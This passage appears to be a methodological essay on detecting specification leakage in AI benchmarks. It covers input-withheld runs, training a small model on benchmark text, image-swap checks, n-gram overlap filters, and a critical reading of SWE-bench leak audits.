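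Both runs use the same questions, so the results should be compared question by question. Suppose the model gets 40 questions right only with the detailed instruction and 10 right only with the minimal one. If the detail made no difference, the two numbers should be about equal, and a split of 40 to 10 would be extremely unlikely. The difference in accuracy is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 22.

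The left column shows that in normal use, when the model has the photographs, the detailed wording adds only 6 points, because the model could get most of the answers from them anyway. That gain is much closer than the 46% to the likely inflation of the published score. Part of it may even be legitimate, because a photograph might show several channels, and a minimal question that doesn't say which one it means is harder only because it is ambiguous.

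A model's knowledge still has some effect on the comparison. The words "muddy channel" help only if the model has learned what floods do. This combined effect of wording and knowledge counts as part of the leak, which seems right because removing the words removes the effect.

A model that saw the benchmark in training may recognize a question by its exact wording. A shortened version might no longer trigger that memory, in which case the score would fall just as if the author had removed a leak. A third version of the instruction, which keeps every fact but changes the phrasing, can distinguish these two explanations. If the score without the photographs stays near 46%, the model is using the facts. If it drops to about 31%, the model was probably recognizing the text. A leak in the options needs its own test because it raises the scores in both rows. The simplest is to show the model the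 four options without the question.

### Training a model on the benchmark's own text

The test so far measures what a model can answer without studying the benchmark, so it can miss clues that show up only across many questions, as the word "never" did in the older inference datasets. In VSI-Bench, which asks about videos of indoor spaces, more than half of the counting questions have the answer 2. In the CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and bookcases are the closer object in none of the 42 that mention them.

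Brown and colleagues look for such patterns by training a small language model, Qwen2-7B, on the benchmark's own questions, options and correct answers, without the images. They split the benchmark at random into five parts, train the model on four of them and test it on the fifth. They repeat this until they have tested every part, so the model that answers a question has never trained on it. If the trained model does much better than the same model did before training, the benchmark's text contains patterns that a model can learn.

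| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |

All of these scores are without images, and the gains are calculated from unrounded scores. On multiple-choice questions, the score is the average probability that the model gives to the correct option. On questions with numerical answers, it depends on how close the model's answer is to the correct one.

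MMStar serves as a comparison because its creators selected questions that need the image. Before training, the model scored 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, both close to chance. In an ordinary input-withheld run, the two benchmarks would have looked equally sound. But training added 13.6 points on those VSI-Bench questions and only 5.4 on MMStar.

Training the small model hardly helped on MMMU, although GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images. Brown and colleagues infer that success on MMMU comes mostly from knowledge. That is plausible, but individual questions could still leak their answers. If one question mentions a muddy channel and another has a badly chosen option that reveals the answer, the small model has no shared pattern to learn, but a strong model could exploit both clues without training. The training test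 and the comparison of detailed and minimal instructions therefore detect different faults, and a benchmark can pass one and fail the other.

A pattern across questions isn't strictly specification leakage, since no single instruction contains the answer. But it still matters when judging a published score, because developers often train models on questions that resemble a benchmark's. Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 new questions from VSI-Bench's templates, using other rooms, and trained a video model on them. Its VSI-Bench score rose from 36.7 to 57.1. Without the videos, its score rose almost as much, from 25.9 to 44.7. Someone who saw only the first gain might conclude that the model had become much better at understanding space.

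The exact gains depend on how answers are scored and how questions are split. On CV-Bench, the untrained model often began its answer with a word instead of an option letter, and Brown and colleagues gave it chance credit for those answers. Marking them wrong would have raised the gain from 13.1 to about 18.4, but part of that would have come from learning the answer format. On VSI-Bench, several questions can concern the same room, so a model might pick up facts about the room from the training questions. Keeping each room's questions together in one part of the split reduced the gain slightly, from 17.9 to 17.0.

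A small gain is weaker evidence than a large one, because a better model might find patterns that Qwen2-7B missed. Withholding the input also can't reveal a shortcut that lies partly in the input. For example, if all the photographs of edible mushrooms came from one website and carried its logo, a model that could see the photographs could answer "Is this mushroom safe to eat?" just by spotting the logo. The test would miss this shortcut, because a model given only the text would do no better than chance.

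### Whether the model ignores the input when it has it

If a model answers a question correctly without the photograph, the photograph isn't necessary. The model may still use the photograph when it has one, just as a person who could guess that a banana is yellow may still look at it.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, give the example of a question about the colour of a sidewalk. The photograph shows the colour, but the question and its options strongly favour "gray" even without it. Either source is enough. To identify such items, they test models with the image and the text, with each alone, and with neither. If the estimated chances of a correct answer are *p*ᵥ with the image alone, *p*ₜ with the text alone and *p*₀ with neither, their measure of this kind of redundancy is

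min(*p*ᵥ, *p*ₜ) − *p*₀

With values of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.25, the measure is 0.55, so either source alone would raise the chance of success by at least that much. A low *p*ᵥ would lower the measure, and such an item would depend mainly on its text. The measure describes an item better than "answerable without the image" does, but it doesn't show which source a model relied on when it had both.

Wrong answers offer some indirect evidence of whether models use the picture. In the Vietnamese benchmark, Dang and colleagues compared each model's errors with its answers to the same questions without the picture. On average, 42% of the errors repeated the answer given without the picture, which the researchers take as a sign that the models stuck to that answer despite the picture. Some of these matches must be coincidence. A four-option question has only three wrong answers, so two unrelated wrong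 answers will match a third of the time, and more often if one of them is especially tempting. The overlap suggests that models sometimes disregard the picture, but probably in far fewer than 42% of their errors. The same models also scored 21 points higher with the pictures, so they clearly used many of them.

A more direct check is to replace the input with one that should change the answer. The author keeps the question and options and finds a second photograph, such as one of a red brick sidewalk, for which the question still makes sense but a different option is correct. A person should confirm the new answer without seeing the old one. Then the model answers the question with each photograph. If it switches from "gray" to "red", it used the photograph. If it sticks with "gray", it probably relied on the wording or on the usual color of sidewalks. Any other answer suggests it had trouble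 with the new photograph, and the item should not count as evidence either way.

The author only needs to do this for a sample of the questions that the model answered without the input. Suppose the author finds second photographs for 40 of the 92, and the model gives the new correct answer on 30, the old one on 8 and something else on 2. This model evidently uses the photographs when it has them. The run without photographs still shows that the 92 questions are poor evidence about vision, because another model that couldn't see might get just as many of them right.

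The second photograph has to have a correct answer among the options. An image taken from another question usually doesn't, and a model that then repeats its old answer may just be choosing the least bad option. Zhang and colleagues swapped images between questions to create bad items and see whether their method would find them. The approach of Goyal and colleagues is closer to what the check needs. They rebuilt their dataset of questions about photographs so that each question came with a pair of images that have different answers.

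Leaky wording can make a swap unfair. If the question mentions "the gray sidewalk" and the new photograph shows a red one, the two contradict each other, and a model that follows the text hasn't clearly made a mistake. The author should remove the false detail or leave that item out. Whatever the new photograph shows, a model may still rely on the wording when it agrees with the photograph and use the photograph only when the two conflict. Switching to "red" therefore shows that the model can use the photograph, but doesn't prove that it needed the first one to answer "gray".

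## Testing for leakage by withholding the input: programs, edits and documents

A model that can't see a photograph will still pick the right one of four options about a quarter of the time, but it can't guess a working program. In the library item, a model given only "Translate this C program into Rust" and no C file has practically no chance of writing a program that prints the right fine for all twenty test values. So when the output is long, even one success without the input needs an explanation other than luck.

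A model can score points on some long tasks without doing the work. If the tests for an editing task already pass on the original file, a model gets full marks for returning it unchanged. If the score is a similarity rating, even a poor output earns some points. The benchmark's author can find this baseline score by scoring a trivial output, such as an unedited file or a blank page.

Partial success also matters more. Suppose the long library instruction described everything except the rule about 10,000 days. Without the C file, a model might pass nineteen tests and fail the one that tries 12,000 days. If the benchmark requires all twenty, this program scores the same as an empty file, and the author would not learn that the instruction had given away nearly the whole program. It is better to save the result of every test. The tests that a model passes with the input and fails without it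 measure whether it read the input.

### What to withhold

| Task | What to withhold | What the model still needs | How the input might come back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | The source program | The names and data format that the tests use | Error reports that include the expected output |
| Code editing | The original file, including any highlighted part | The names of the functions to change | Code pasted into the instruction, or another task that uses the same file |
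| Interface reconstruction | The working interface, or every screen after the first | The window size and the permitted software libraries | A list of page elements sent along with the screenshot |
| Repository tasks | The repository and its history | A folder to write in | An installed copy of the same package, or a download |

The author should supply the items in the third column in both runs.

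Repository tasks are the hardest to test this way. The hidden tests need the whole repository, so the scoring program has to add the model's files to a complete copy after the model has finished. Failure is also weak evidence that the instructions don't leak the answer, because a model that knows what to change may still write code that doesn't work with functions it has never seen. The staged bug reports in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* reveal more than a single run because they also show whether the model can name the right files or explain the fix.

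An agent may also recover the withheld input. If the repository belongs to a public Python package, an agent with internet access can install the package and read its source. The author should therefore disconnect the network, delete installed copies of the package and read the command log of every successful run.

Withheld material can still reach the model in less obvious ways. Grynets, Fedorchuk and Lyashkevych (2026), in *Leakage-Resistant Evaluation of AI-Generated Database Specifications in Specification-Driven Migration*, found that the record identifiers in their own benchmark contained the correct labels. They stopped sending identifiers to the model and added two automatic checks. One puts a unique marker in every field that the model must not see, then searches the requests, logs and outputs for those markers. The other rewrites all the labels and confirms that the requests stay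 byte-for-byte identical.

Both checks would work for withheld inputs too. An author could add a nonsense comment to each withheld file and search for it in everything the model receives, or swap one withheld file for another and confirm that the model's first message doesn't change. Neither check would catch a copy that an agent downloads from elsewhere.

### Translating C programs without the C

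The experiment by Tadesse and colleagues is close to a full input-withheld run, because in one setting the model got a description of each C program and no code. These are GPT-5.2's results on the 300 programs whose descriptions had gone through checking and revision.

| What the model received | Passed on the first attempt | Passed within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| C code | 282 | 296 (98.6%) |
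| Description | 274 | 286 (95.3%) |
| Both | 281 | 295 (98.3%) |

On a translation benchmark that supplied both, the ability to read C would therefore account for only three percentage points of a model's score, the difference between 95.3% and 98.3%.

That three-point gap comes from very few programs. Since 285 programs passed in all three settings, either 9 or 10 must have passed with both sources but failed with the description alone, and at most one can have done the opposite. Luck would rarely produce such a lopsided split, so the code probably did help. But Tadesse and colleagues ran the code-only setting in three experiments, and GPT-5.2 passed 295, 291 and 296 programs. Its results varied by five programs under the same conditions, which is about half the gap attributed to reading the C code.

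The Rust code also suggests which source the model used when it had both. Given only the C, GPT-5.2 replaced the original algorithm with a cleaner equivalent (for example, Rust's built-in square root function instead of a hand-written loop) in only 1.7% of programs. It did so in 90.7% of programs when it had only the description, and in 67.6% when it had both. With both sources, its designs looked more like the ones it wrote without seeing any C. It could still have used the C to check details after taking the overall design from the description.

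*BabelCoder* (2025), a system that uses language models to translate programs and repair the results, makes a similar comparison for Python and Java. On 164 programs, accuracy was 91.46% when the repair prompt contained a checked description but no source code, and 92.68% when it also contained the source, a difference of two programs. The first draft of each translation seems to have come from the Python code, so the repair stage may have had indirect access to it even when the prompt left it out.

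Several features of the C-to-Rust study could have raised the description-only score, most importantly the revision of the descriptions against the scoring tests. Without that revision, the researchers report pass rates of 69–86%, although their tables put the lower figure at 73.7%. GPT-5.2 passed 259 programs from descriptions it had written itself and 291 from the C code, a gap of 32. With descriptions by the weaker GPT-4o-mini, it passed 221, compared with 295 from the C code, a gap of 74. After revision, the gap was 10.

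Ordinary quality control can therefore make the leak worse. A description that a benchmark author has carefully checked against the tests leaves the model with much less need to read the code than a careless description does.

Revision can add details of the algorithm to a description, as it did for one program in the study that calculates cube roots. The program starts from a guess and improves it step by step until the answer is close enough, so the exact number it prints depends on the first guess. The original description mentioned an "iterative method" but left out the guess. The revised one gave the starting value, the full formula and the order of the steps. The prompt for the original description had banned this kind of detail, but revision added it because the tests required it. Tadesse and colleagues acknowledge the problem but didn't measure how often it happened. Some of the 286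 successes may therefore come from descriptions that explain the algorithm as well as the behaviour.

The repair attempts also gave the model more information. After a failure, it received a report that could include the expected and actual outputs, and the expected outputs show how the C program behaves. With GPT-4o-mini's descriptions, GPT-5.2 passed only 111 programs on the first attempt but 221 after three, so about half of its successes came after feedback. Anyone running a similar check should therefore look at first attempts separately. Doing so changes little for the revised descriptions, where the gap on first attempts was 8 programs, but those descriptions had already benefited from the tests.

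The model may also have recalled solutions from its training data. The programs come from CodeNet, a public collection of solutions to programming competition problems, so a model could recognize a problem from its description. Changing a rule in each program, and updating the description and tests to match, would show whether the model relies on a recalled solution.

An ordinary instruction would probably reveal less of the answer than these revised descriptions do. The only way to find out how much it reveals is to run the benchmark without the code.

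### Editing code without the code

In an editing task, the model receives a file and an instruction to change it. In *Can It Edit?*, Cassano, Li and colleagues (2023) wrote two instructions for each of 105 Python problems, both meant to lead to equivalent edits. The "lazy" instruction resembles what a user might type. The "descriptive" one imitates the detailed plan that another model might write after reading the code, and is more than twice as long on average.

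The descriptive instructions raised the share of successful edits by an average of 8.68 percentage points across the models of the time, and GPT-4's score rose from 51.95% to 63.33%. The models had the code in both cases, so the extra detail may have helped by clarifying what the user wanted, which is fair, or by telling the models what they would otherwise have had to work out from the file.

*EDIT-Bench* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reprints an instruction from this benchmark that shows the second possibility. The instruction asks the model to fix a function called `combination_unlimited_rep` and specifies which other function to call and which two arguments to pass. A model could probably write that call without seeing the file.

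Chi and colleagues collected instructions from programmers at work, through an extension for a popular code editor. They turned just over 100 requests into problems with tests, then translated these into other languages for a total of 540 problems. One instruction is just "remove". The file contains two functions, one for removing a point from a graph and one for removing a connection, and both are wrong. The user hadn't highlighted anything to delete, so Chi and colleagues conclude that the user wanted working versions of these functions. Without the file, a model couldn't tell what kind of change the user wanted.

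Instructions from real users can still contain parts of the input. Some users pasted in an error message, and one such message includes the line of code that failed and the mismatched sizes of two arrays, which might be enough to suggest a fix. A benchmark author may want to keep these items because they are realistic, but they are weaker evidence that the model can find a bug by reading code.

The problems that at most half of the 40 tested models solved had instructions roughly a fifth of the usual length. Longer instructions may give part of the answer away, but shorter ones are also more ambiguous, and either could explain the difference. Chi and colleagues varied whether the models saw the highlighted section and the cursor position, but every version included the whole file, so the comparison doesn't help to separate the two explanations.

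Neither benchmark's main results include a run with the instruction and no code. *Edit, But Verify*, an audit of both by Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur (2026), doesn't report one either. The paired instructions of Cassano and colleagues would make such a run fairly easy. A model would attempt each problem four times, with the descriptive and the lazy instruction, each with and without the code. In all four runs it would receive the names and arguments of the functions to change and write only those functions. A program would then insert them into the original file and run the hidden tests. Asking for the whole edited file, as the original benchmark did, would be unfair to a model that had never seen the original file.

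If, for example, the model solved 30 of the 105 problems from the descriptive instructions without the code, and 4 from the lazy ones, the added detail would be replacing the code in about a quarter of the benchmark. If it solved only a few with either set of instructions, the detail would mainly be clarifying the request, and the 8.68-point gain would look fair.

The choice of benchmark matters for this run because weak tests could make an instruction look leaky. In the audit, the older benchmark has a median of 13 tests per problem, which execute every line of the correct solution for the typical problem. EDIT-Bench has a median of 4, which execute only 40% of the file. Among the problems whose tests cover the edited lines poorly, 59% have tests that wouldn't detect changes elsewhere in the file. In one problem, the model must add dropout layers, which switch off parts of a neural network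 at random during training, and the tests count the layers. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur point out that a model could add them, damage the rest of the network and still pass. A model without the file might also pass because of these weak tests, by inventing a new network with the right number of layers.

Other faults could hide a leak. All models failed the same 15 EDIT-Bench problems, and the auditors traced 11 of these failures to the benchmark. In one case, a test expects the wrong sum. Models would fail such problems with or without the code, so these failures should not count as evidence that the instructions don't leak the answer. The auditors also found that 31 of the 108 original problems share the same or nearly the same file with at least one other problem. An agent that can still open files from earlier tasks might find the withheld file among them. Even if it can't, 11 problems about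 the same data-loading file shouldn't count as 11 independent results.

### Rebuilding a dashboard from its opening screen

Withholding part of the input is sometimes more useful than withholding all of it. In *Dashboard2Code*, Niu, Han and colleagues (2026) asked models to explore each of 180 interactive dashboards (pages of charts with menus and sliders) and write code that reproduces it. To test whether exploration was necessary, they gave the best-performing model, Gemini 3 Pro, only the opening screen.

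Another model rated how closely each copy matched the original's responses to clicks and other actions, and the average fell from 77.1 to 62.0 out of 100. A separate rating of the code's layout and logic fell from 81.9 to 73.7. Gemini evidently learned something by exploring, but it kept about 80% of the first score and 90% of the second without using any controls.

The second percentage is misleading because the scoring guide awards 40 points to code with the right kind of interface but seriously faulty interaction. Counting only the points above 40, Gemini kept about 80% of that score too. Niu and colleagues don't report how a dashboard with no working controls would score on either scale, so it is hard to know how much of the remaining score reflects correct guesses about the interaction.

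The drop may also be small because the model explored little when it could. Gemini took an average of 3.3 actions per dashboard and successfully used about 65% of the controls. A model that explored more thoroughly might have gained more from the full dashboard. Whenever a test withholds the input, a small drop can mean that the task doesn't need the input or that the model makes poor use of it.

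Niu and colleagues found that the text on some opening screens revealed how the controls worked. To take an invented example, a menu labelled "Select region" above a chart of sales by region leaves little to discover. To test this, they gave the model the full dashboard but replaced its visible labels with names like "Option1" and "Title1". The code rating fell from 81.9 to 60.3, a much larger drop than removing exploration caused. The 60.3 is too high, because it includes ratings of code that didn't run.

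The labels are part of the input, so this isn't strictly specification leakage, but it is a similar problem for measuring exploration because the opening screen reveals part of what the model is supposed to find out. The researchers kept the guessable dashboards, arguing that inferring behaviour from text is also a useful ability. That is reasonable as long as nobody reads the score as a measure of exploration alone.

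### A baseline that only measures length

For documents, a very simple program can sometimes replace the model in the run that withholds the input. Grynets and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether language models can find defects in short English descriptions of database programs. Each of the 494 items pairs a program with a description that is either sound or has one deliberate defect, such as a missing condition or an invented operation. The model should compare the two and report any defect.

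The researchers also tried a rule that ignores the program and the meaning of the description, and calls a description defective if it has fewer characters than a threshold. They used half of the items to set a separate threshold for each of 19 kinds of quality check, and tested the rule on the other half. They scored it by averaging the share of defective descriptions it caught and the share of sound ones it accepted, so a rule that always reported a defect would get 0.50. The length rule got 0.88, compared with 0.87 for GPT-4o, 0.89 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

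The rule worked because the researchers had created many of the defects by deleting information, which shortened the descriptions. It did worse on some defects that added false information. A good score on this benchmark therefore can't show that a model compared the description with the program, though the result doesn't mean that the models were only measuring length. The researchers recommend matching sound and defective descriptions for length, which would remove this clue.

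Besides giving a verdict, the models had to report types of defect and quote the faulty passage, which a length rule can't do. The reported types included the correct one in 84–92% of the defective items, and where the benchmark marked the faulty passage, the model's quotation overlapped with it 92–93% of the time. Requiring a longer answer makes guessing harder here, as it does with programs, but it doesn't guarantee that the model used the input. A model might spot a vague or contradictory sentence from the description alone, and for one quality check the list of possible defect types named the terms at fault. To measure how many defects the models can identify from the descriptions alone, the same models would have to repeat the task without the database programs.

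## Comparing the instruction with the answer

An input-withheld run can take a lot of compute for long tasks, and it doesn't show which sentence gave the answer away. Benchmark developers have both the instruction and the reference answer, so they can also compare the two texts directly. The simplest comparisons take a few lines of code and can check thousands of items in seconds, but they find little besides copied text.

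### Measuring shared text

In *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis had a language model write prompts while it could see the reference answer, so they needed a filter for prompts that copied too much of that answer. The filter splits each text into n-grams, in this case every run of six consecutive characters, including spaces. For example, "return 0" splits into "return", "eturn " and "turn 0".

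Let I be the set of runs in the full instruction, A the set in the reference answer and R the set in the bare request. The leakage score is

|(I ∩ A) − R| / |A − R|

The denominator is the number of runs that appear in the answer but not in the bare request. The numerator is the number of those runs that also appear in the instruction. The score is 0 if the instruction adds none of them and 1 if it adds all of them.

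For the library item, the bare request is "Translate this C program into Rust." To keep the counting short, suppose that the reference answer is a single line of Rust:

`if days > 10000 { return 0; }`

This line has 29 characters, so it has 24 six-character runs, none of which appear in the bare request. The score depends on what the author adds to the request.

| Added text | Runs shared with the answer | Score |
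|---|---|---|
| The line of Rust itself | 24 of 24 | 1.00 |
| "Values over 10000 days should return 0." | 7 of 24 | 0.29 |
| "A book more than ten thousand days late costs nothing." | 1 of 24 | 0.04 |
| "Take care with implausibly large values." | 0 of 24 | 0.00 |

The second and third additions reveal the same rule, but the third scores far lower because it expresses the rule in different words. The only run it shares with the answer is the word "days" with a space on either side. The last addition only narrows the search, and it scores zero.

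To decide how high a score is too high, Richter and colleagues set a separate threshold for each of four datasets, using complete prompts that they assumed to be fair. They chose the 99th percentile of those prompts' scores so that very few of them would be rejected. They then applied these thresholds to prompts that the language model had written without any guidelines.

| Dataset | Threshold | Fair prompts rejected | Model-written prompts rejected | Rejected with answer patterns added |
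|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Math-Abstain (exam mathematics) | 0.30 | 0.0% | 10.0% | 16.7% |
| GSM8K-Abstain (school mathematics) | 0.45 | 0.0% | 7.3% | 8.6% |
| MediQ-Initial (medical questions) | 0.40 | 0.0% | 6.7% | 18.0% |
| MBPP-Incomplete (short Python programs) | 0.25 | 0.3% | 3.1% | 3.1% |

The researchers chose the thresholds to produce the low false-positive rates in the third column, so those rates are less impressive than they look. The exam mathematics set also had only 30 validation questions, and finding no false positives among 30 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%. The thresholds differ too much between datasets to reuse on another benchmark, but the method of setting them is easy to copy with some instructions known to be fair.

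The rejection rates don't show how many prompts leaked. The researchers inspected prompts by hand and found that most were genuine, while the outliers copied the answer word for word. They don't report what share of all leaks the filter caught, and they acknowledge that it misses several kinds.

### What the overlap score misses

One kind is a bare conclusion, such as "The final answer is 42" in the instruction for a school mathematics problem. The reference answer to such a problem is usually a worked solution several sentences long, so the instruction repeats almost none of it. The number 42 is also shorter than a run of six characters, so it counts only if the characters around it match too. If the whole reference answer is a short number or an option letter, it has no runs, and the formula divides by zero.

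Richter and colleagues added a list of answer patterns to catch bare conclusions. They include phrases such as "The correct answer is" and "The best option is", followed by the item's actual answer. They also include formats that often mark an answer, such as bold type, a box or an equals sign. The filter rejects any prompt that contains one of these patterns.

The patterns nearly tripled the rejection rate for medical questions, from 6.7% to 18.0%, so overlap alone had evidently missed many suspicious prompts. They made no difference for Python programs, which people rarely introduce with phrases like "The best option is". Patterns can also raise false alarms. If a mathematics problem includes the fact that x = 12 and the answer is also 12, the equals-sign pattern will match that fact even though the problem needs it. Some giveaways will still get past the patterns, since wording such as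 "you should end up with 42" doesn't match any phrase in the published list.

Neither check helps much when the instruction paraphrases the answer, as the ten thousand days example shows, or when it only narrows the search, as in the earlier question about a patient's skin reaction.

The score can also be low when the instruction gives away an important part of a long answer, because it measures only the share of the answer that is copied. If the reference solution had 40 lines of similar length, copying the crucial 10,000-day rule word for word would score only about 0.03. An author could reduce this problem by scoring each line of the solution separately and looking at the highest score.

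The choice of bare request also matters, because the formula excludes any text that the request shares with the answer. In a benchmark built from real bug reports, a fixed sentence such as "Fix the bug described below" would be a safer baseline than the original report. If the person who reported the bug pasted in the fix, using the report as the baseline would subtract the very text the formula is meant to detect.

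A check that takes more computation uses a language model to look for clues. Richter and colleagues gave a model the original incomplete question and the longer prompt, and asked it to reconstruct the reference answer word for word. They measured how much of the answer's text it recovered in the right order. This is similar to an input-withheld run, except that the model is told to look for clues and the score depends on matching the text rather than solving the task. On the three question-answering datasets, the answers were no easier to reconstruct from the filtered prompts than from the complete originals.

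The reference programs in the Python dataset were easier to reconstruct, but that isn't necessarily a fault. One task asks for a function that checks whether a string represents an integer. The tests require it to return Python's empty value, `None`, for an empty string, instead of the more natural `False`. The prompt has to mention this quirk for the task to be fair, and mentioning it makes the reference program easier to reconstruct. A high score on either check is therefore a reason to read the instruction, but it doesn't prove that the instruction is unfair.

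### Searching for paths, patches and commits

In coding tasks, the answer often contains strings that are easy to search for, such as file paths and function names. This matters a great deal in *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026), where the answer is a list of files. The model or search tool gets some text from a developer's work, such as the output of a failed test, and has to find the files in the repository that the developer should read next. If the text contains the path of the right file, the task becomes simple string matching.

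They removed such text from the instructions while building the benchmark, then ran a final check for four kinds of leak and found none. The check covered the exact path of a correct file, the raw text of the developers' fix, the identifier of the commit (a saved change to a repository) that contained the fix, and model-generated suggestions or review comments.

This result is narrower than it may sound, as Qin and Xie acknowledge. In one of their tasks, the output of a failed test mentions `debug_test.go`, and the correct answer is `debug.go`. The path of the correct file doesn't appear in the output, so the task passes the check. But by convention in Go, `debug_test.go` contains the tests for `debug.go`, and anyone who knows this can guess the answer without looking at the repository. Qin and Xie deliberately kept this kind of clue because real developers see it too. That is reasonable,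 but success on this task is weak evidence that a model can search a repository.

In another task, the model must find the tests that go with a change to `clap_mangen/src/render.rs`. Both correct files are in `clap_mangen/tests/testsuite/`. The instruction doesn't include their paths, but it reveals their package. It also includes the fact that the developers changed two existing test files, so the model doesn't have to work out how many to look for.

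Qin and Xie's own analysis suggests that such clues are common. For 287 tasks, they compared the words in the instruction, excluding file paths, with the words in the correct files' paths and the names of relevant functions. They labelled 96 tasks as mainly having a direct textual link to the answer. Their rules never give this label to the 101 tasks based on failed tests, so the 96 make up about half of the remaining 186. A shared word is often harmless, since a report about rendering will use the word "render". Still, a benchmark with no exact leaks can have many tasks whose wording points toward the answer.

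*DDBench* (2026), a benchmark for debugging software that runs on several machines at once, uses a more thorough procedure. Its reviewer starts with the written solution and lists the terms that the task description must not contain, including function and variable names, constants, file paths and commit identifiers. The reviewer searches the description for these terms, then reads it sentence by sentence for leaks of meaning. One warning sign is a sentence whose opposite states the fix. For example, "The program does not check for large values" implies that the fix is to add that check. The reviewer also checks whether the whole description conveys the same information as the solution's account of the cause, which could reveal a leak that no single sentence contains.

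When the reviewer finds a leak, the next step depends on how a developer could have learned the leaked fact. The reviewer must remove the fact if learning it requires reading the source code, or if it reveals where or how to make the fix. The rules are less strict for a fact that someone could discover by observing the running system, as long as it doesn't reveal the location of the fix. Other benchmarks would benefit from this distinction too, because bug reports normally describe symptoms, and deleting every clue would leave the model with nothing to investigate.

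### Reading the tasks

A language model can do some of this reading, and *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* uses one to judge how necessary each hint is and how much it discloses. But the best-known figures on leakage in coding benchmarks come from people who read SWE-bench tasks in 2024. SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Each is based on an issue, which is a bug report or feature request posted on the code-sharing website GitHub. Two smaller versions, SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified, have 300 and 500 tasks.

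In *AGENTLESS*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) compared every issue in Lite with the developers' fix. They found the exact fix in 4.3% of the issues (13 tasks). Another 9.7% (29 tasks) described all the steps of the solution in words. In 5.0%, the issue proposed a solution that differed from the developers' fix and could mislead a model. A further 10.0% left out information that the model needed, such as the exact wording of an error message. About half of the issues named the file that needed the change.

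These categories show why "contains a proposed solution" is a poor definition of a leak. People who report bugs often suggest fixes, and some of those fixes are wrong. A model that copies a suggested fix passes the task only if the fix is correct, so the reader has to compare the suggestion with the reference solution.

The coding tools that Xia and colleagues compared did better on issues that described the steps of the fix. Leakage probably explains part of this, but bugs that their reporters already know how to fix may also be easier than average.

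They then cut Lite to 249 tasks by removing those with an exact fix, a misleading suggestion or too little information, but kept those that described all the steps. Their own tool's score rose from 32.0% to 33.7%, and the best tool's rose from 43.0% to 45.8%. Scores rose, even though removing leaks should normally lower them, because most of the discarded tasks had other faults that made them harder to pass.

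### What the SWE-Bench+ figures measure

In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) examined the tasks solved by SWE-agent, a coding agent running GPT-4. Three of the researchers independently compared each fix that passed the tests with the developers' own fix, then settled disagreements by discussion. They found that the solution had leaked in 18 tasks in Lite and 37 in Verified.

Both numbers are often hard to interpret because it is unclear what they are a share of. The text describes a review of all the issues in the two benchmarks, which would make the leaky share 6% of Lite and 7.4% of Verified. But a table in the same paper gives both shares as 33%, because it divides by the 54 and 112 tasks that the agent solved instead of by all the tasks in each benchmark. The paper's later calculations treat every leaky task as solved, so the counts probably leave out leaky tasks that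 the agent failed. That would also fit with Xia and colleagues' finding that 42 tasks in Lite contained either the exact fix or all the steps.

The counts also include solutions that appeared only in the GitHub discussion below the issue. Aleithan and colleagues write that models receive this discussion as input. But in the standard task, as *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) describes it, the model gets only the issue description and the repository as it was before the fix, so a solution posted in a later comment can't leak through the instruction. Some of the leaks are certainly real, such as an issue in the mathematics library SymPy whose description contained the exact code change. But Aleithan and colleagues don't separate these from leaks in the discussion, so their count can support at most 37 real leaks among the tasks the agent solved in Verified.

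In the best-known result, the agent's score on Verified fell from 22.4% to 10.0% after the researchers removed suspicious fixes. Leakage alone does not account for this fall, because they also removed 14 fixes they judged incorrect and 11 they judged incomplete. Simple arithmetic can separate the effect of leakage from the effect of removing these 25 fixes.

| Fixes that still count | Lite (300 tasks) | Verified (500 tasks) |
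|---|---|---|
| All that passed the tests | 54 (18.0%) | 112 (22.4%) |
| Without the leaks | 36 (12.0%) | 75 (15.0%) |
| Also without incorrect and incomplete fixes | 28 (9.3%) | 50 (10.0%) |

On Verified, leaks therefore account for at most 7.4 of the 12.4 points, since the agent might have solved some of the 37 tasks without the leaked solution. Finding out would require deleting the solution from each issue and running the agent again.

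The other 5 points are also uncertain, because at least one of the paper's examples of an incorrect fix looks correct. The agent's code reverses the keys of a Python dictionary (a table that matches keys to values), while the developers' code reverses the dictionary itself. Both versions do the same thing, since reversing a dictionary in Python produces only its keys, but the researchers conclude that the results are entirely different.

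For the full benchmark, the paper reports a fall from 12.47% to 3.97%, although elsewhere it gives the second figure as 5.49%. The starting figure counts 286 solved tasks. The researchers examined only 251 of these, because they couldn't confirm from the logs that the other 35 had passed every test. They judged 91 of the 251 fixes to be sound, which gives 3.97%. Adding back the 35 gives 5.49%. The lower figure therefore counts the 35 unexamined tasks as unsolved, so part of the larger fall isn't due to leaks or weak tests.

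Later papers have sometimes simplified the findings further. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reports that the issue description contained the complete solution in 32.67% of the cases examined, but doesn't mention that this figure includes solutions found in comments. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) is more precise on one point, attributing the fall of more than half to both leakage and weak tests.

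SWE-bench Verified still contained leaks after human review, probably because the reviewers were looking for other faults. OpenAI told them in its *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* that the benchmark relies on issues being specified well enough for an engineer to solve them. An issue that includes the fix meets this standard, so a reviewer looking for missing information has little reason to object to it.

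An author who has people read tasks for leaks should therefore ask them about leaks directly. The readers should check every task, including those no model has solved, and mark each sentence that gives something away and the part of the solution it reveals. They should read only the text that the model will receive. Having two people read some of the tasks would also help, since engineers who reviewed automated warnings about SWE-Bench Pro rejected many of the ones about leakage.

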